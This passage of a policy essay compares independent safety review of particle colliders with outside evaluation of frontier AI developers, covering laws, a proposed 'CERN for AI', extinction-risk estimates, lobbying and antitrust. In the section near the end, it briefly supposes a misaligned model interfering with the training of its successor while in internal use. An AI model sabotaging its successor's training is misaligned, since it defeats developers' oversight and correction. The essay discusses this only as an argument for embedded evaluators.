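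But SB 53 doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, only to disclose the extent to which they did. A tougher California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's amended RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. That office is the nearest thing in American law to the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison, although its powers are much weaker.

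The federal government has relied mainly on pledges. According to Anthropic, companies promised under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz observes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to accept its four assessors. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with their developers. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the center was about to get a new director, and that Representative Jay Obernolte was preparing a federal AI bill without the support of his colleague Sam Liccardo. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

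Congress could require independent review of American AI developers with an ordinary law, just as it could have for Brookhaven. The lack of a US regulator is therefore a political choice in both cases.

### A "CERN for AI"

Several researchers and politicians have proposed a large public laboratory for AI modelled on CERN. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested one in 2017. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, invoked CERN in February 2025 when she announced a plan for very large European computing centers. Supporters mostly admire CERN's science, openness and ability to pool money from many countries, and few say much about its legal status.

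The name covers two different designs. A laboratory the EU set up under its own law would answer to the EU's courts. A laboratory founded by treaty, as CERN was, would probably have immunity from national courts and inspectors, and the Commission could enforce the AI Act against it only if the laboratory's members agreed. Even if the laboratory had no immunity, the Act would not cover models it developed and used solely for scientific research. A treaty laboratory that built the world's most capable model could therefore face less outside scrutiny than a company does now.

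Concentrating AI research in a single laboratory might also make the competence problem worse. So many particle physicists worked with CERN that few disinterested experts were left to review the LHC. AI still has rival companies, universities and nonprofits whose researchers have no stake in each other's models. If one laboratory hired most of the best researchers and gave the rest access to its machines, few disinterested experts would be left to review its work.

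A public laboratory would have some safety advantages. It would have no shareholders, its member states would control its budget, and it would have less reason to hide evidence if it had no competitors. Budget control probably does little by itself, since CERN's member states never used theirs to create a panel on catastrophic risk. The founders would do better to establish a review body in the treaty. The treaty could waive the laboratory's immunity for safety inspections, let the review body halt the training of a model, and have ministries outside science choose its members. Governments can agree on such terms most easily before they have spent any money.

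### Probabilities that nobody calls zero

CERN officials had instructions to describe the chance of disaster as zero. In September 2025, Amodei told an audience that there was a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI. His estimate covered more than extinction, but a physicist defending a collider would not have said anything similar.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, conducted the largest survey of specialists, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 percent. The CERN theorists' upper bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC was 2 × 10^-8, or 2.5 million times smaller.

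Other forecasters are far less worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3 percent for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 0.38 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and hardly changed their estimates. Both exercises predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, so the same people might answer differently now.

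The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of a species building its successor. There is also no theory of AI comparable to the well-tested one physicists use to calculate the risk from an asteroid. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and their record on elections or wars reveals little about how well they can predict events that have never happened.

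The survey gives them some support. When Grace and colleagues asked a different group about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median answer was higher, at 10 percent. A particular route to extinction cannot be more likely than extinction by any route, so the wording of the question shifted the answer by at least as much as the gap between many experts' estimates. Only about 15 percent of the researchers they contacted took part. Knowing how to train a model also does not make someone good at predicting its effect on civilization.

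Sceptics also doubt the reasoning behind the numbers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will decide how quickly to adopt AI and how much power to give it, and that ordinary safeguards can keep a capable system under control. This is a stronger argument than the older one that capable systems were decades away. But it depends on the safeguards working inside AI companies as well as outside them, and outside assessors are trying to find out whether they do.

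The case for review hardly depends on which group is right. A $5 million review of a collider would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of extinction by 6 in 100 billion. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is 60 million times larger than that reduction. A sceptic who put the risk at one in a million, far below either group, would still find a review worthwhile if it reduced that risk by one part in 16,000. Low probability is therefore a poor reason not to review AI, though it was a respectable one for RHIC. If the estimates are as unreliable as the sceptics think, there is more reason to collect evidence.

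Developers can still make a version of the collider argument, because they make decisions about one model at a time. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automation by Opus 4.6 was very low. Suppose the total risk of extinction is 5 percent, spread evenly over the next 500 large models. Each model would then carry a risk of about one in 10,000, and a company could call every one of them fairly safe. Only someone who looks at the whole series would see the total risk, which is a good argument for a standing body.

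### A constituency on each side

In October 2026 AP-NORC, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, reported that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. Public doubts about the LHC had no effect, but with AI, some organizations exist to turn such opinions into pressure.

PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, and the Future of Life Institute, which never campaigned about colliders, has organized open letters on AI since 2015. Current and former employees of AI companies have also spoken out. The evaluators are a small interest group for review because their work depends on it, whereas no one lobbied for more review of colliders because no one made a living from it. Transluce plans to report how the conditions of its work at OpenAI compare with a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, and Apollo has published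 its own principles for embedded evaluation.

Much of the public's anger about AI concerns issues other than catastrophic risk, such as jobs, children who grow attached to chatbots, and the electricity that data centers use. The victims of these harms can call a legislator, as Brookhaven's neighbors could over the tritium leak, though the neighbors' campaign did nothing about strangelets. A movement against AI's everyday harms could likewise win stricter rules for chatbots and leave catastrophic risk to the companies. But it could also lead to oversight of catastrophic risk, since the same regulator might handle both.

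The opponents of AI regulation have much more money than the physicists had. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that favors stricter rules. Both sides are now organized, so AI regulation no longer fits Wilson's category of policies whose costs fall on a quiet few and whose beneficiaries don't organize.

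Outside reviewers can strengthen this constituency by giving it findings to cite. NPR reported that METR's November findings led some people in the field to call for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. A collider laboratory would have feared that an outside panel would prompt similar calls for regulation.

### Licenses, rivals and the antitrust problem

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in the technology. The agency he first proposed would have resembled Posner's board in having the power to forbid an experiment, and his later testimony shows why a developer might fear such a body.

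The fear of losing control of later projects should be stronger at an AI company than at a laboratory. In the earlier model of a director's choice, a standing review body becomes less attractive to the director as the number of later projects grows. A collider director expects a few large projects in a career, but an AI developer releases several models a year. Each delay can also lead customers to move to a rival that nobody is reviewing.

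A rule that applied equally to all developers would remove much of that disadvantage. This may be why Amodei asked every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, although he committed Anthropic to go first. But companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from jointly restricting supply. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, claiming that the company leaders' public support for slower development amounted to such an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce that November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

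An independent reviewer with legal authority would avoid much of this difficulty, since companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. CERN never faced the problem because its member states were allowed to cooperate and had founded it for that purpose.

Opponents of licensing also worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety reports that a start-up cannot, so a license may protect them from competition. Physicists had no similar complaint, because no start-ups were trying to build a rival to the LHC. Developers who release their models for anyone to download have a particular reason to object to licensing, because they cannot recall a model if a regulator later changes its mind.

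Capture is also a risk outside licensing. OpenAI has published the areas it wants outside assessors to test and the principles it wants them to follow, including giving it time to fix problems before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators and protect their independence. Both documents may be sensible, and governments have produced few of their own. But if a future regulator adopts them, the companies will have written many of the rules for their own assessment.

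Working for the government does not guarantee an examiner's independence either. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim of Columbia University why its bank supervisors had missed so much. He found that they had been too deferential to the banks. METR's staff at Anthropic lack the legal authority those supervisors had, and they also lack the supervisors' protection from being fired by the companies they examined.

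### Where the comparison with colliders breaks down

RHIC had a clear moment at which a reviewer could have said stop, because the supposed danger did not exist until the laboratory had built and tested the collider and begun colliding gold nuclei. AI development has no such moment, because a company trains a model for months, saves copies along the way, lets its own staff use some of them, and may keep training after release.

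For years, outside testers usually saw only the finished version of an AI model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers may appear while a company uses a model internally. For example, a misaligned model might interfere with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds when one misbehaves, which testing the model alone cannot reveal. According to Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at the AI company Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so a reviewer has to test the whole system.

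A reviewer of AI therefore needs a permanent place inside the company, whereas a collider panel could have finished its work in a few months. Staying makes it harder for the reviewer to remain independent, since people who share an office for years tend to become friends. It also gives the reviewer many chances to correct an early mistake, which a panel that approved a collider would not have had.

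AI also produces small accidents. Humanity has survived every AI failure so far and learned from some of them. The companies promised outsiders deeper access within weeks of that summer's incidents. Familiar accidents also made reform easier in biology and space launches. But small accidents are an imperfect guide to catastrophe, because companies may fix the faults they reveal and miss one that appears only in a much more capable system.

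Rivalry is the difference most likely to hinder review. Brookhaven and CERN competed for discoveries, but each published its safety case in full and even criticized the other's. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report to keep it from competitors, and had a safety reason to do so because faster rivals might take more risks. Any developer can also believe that it is more careful than the others and argue that pausing for a review would give the lead to a less careful rival.

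The last difference is the harm a delay could do. If CERN had started the LHC a year later, physicists would have waited a year longer for the Higgs boson, but a year's delay in AI could lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have brought forward treatments that save 1 percent of them, a year's delay would lead to 600,000 deaths. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 13,000. That is over a million times the break-even point for the collider review, but only 2 percent of the risk the superforecasters estimated. Reviewers who work alongside the developers, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, need not cause a delay unless they find a problem.
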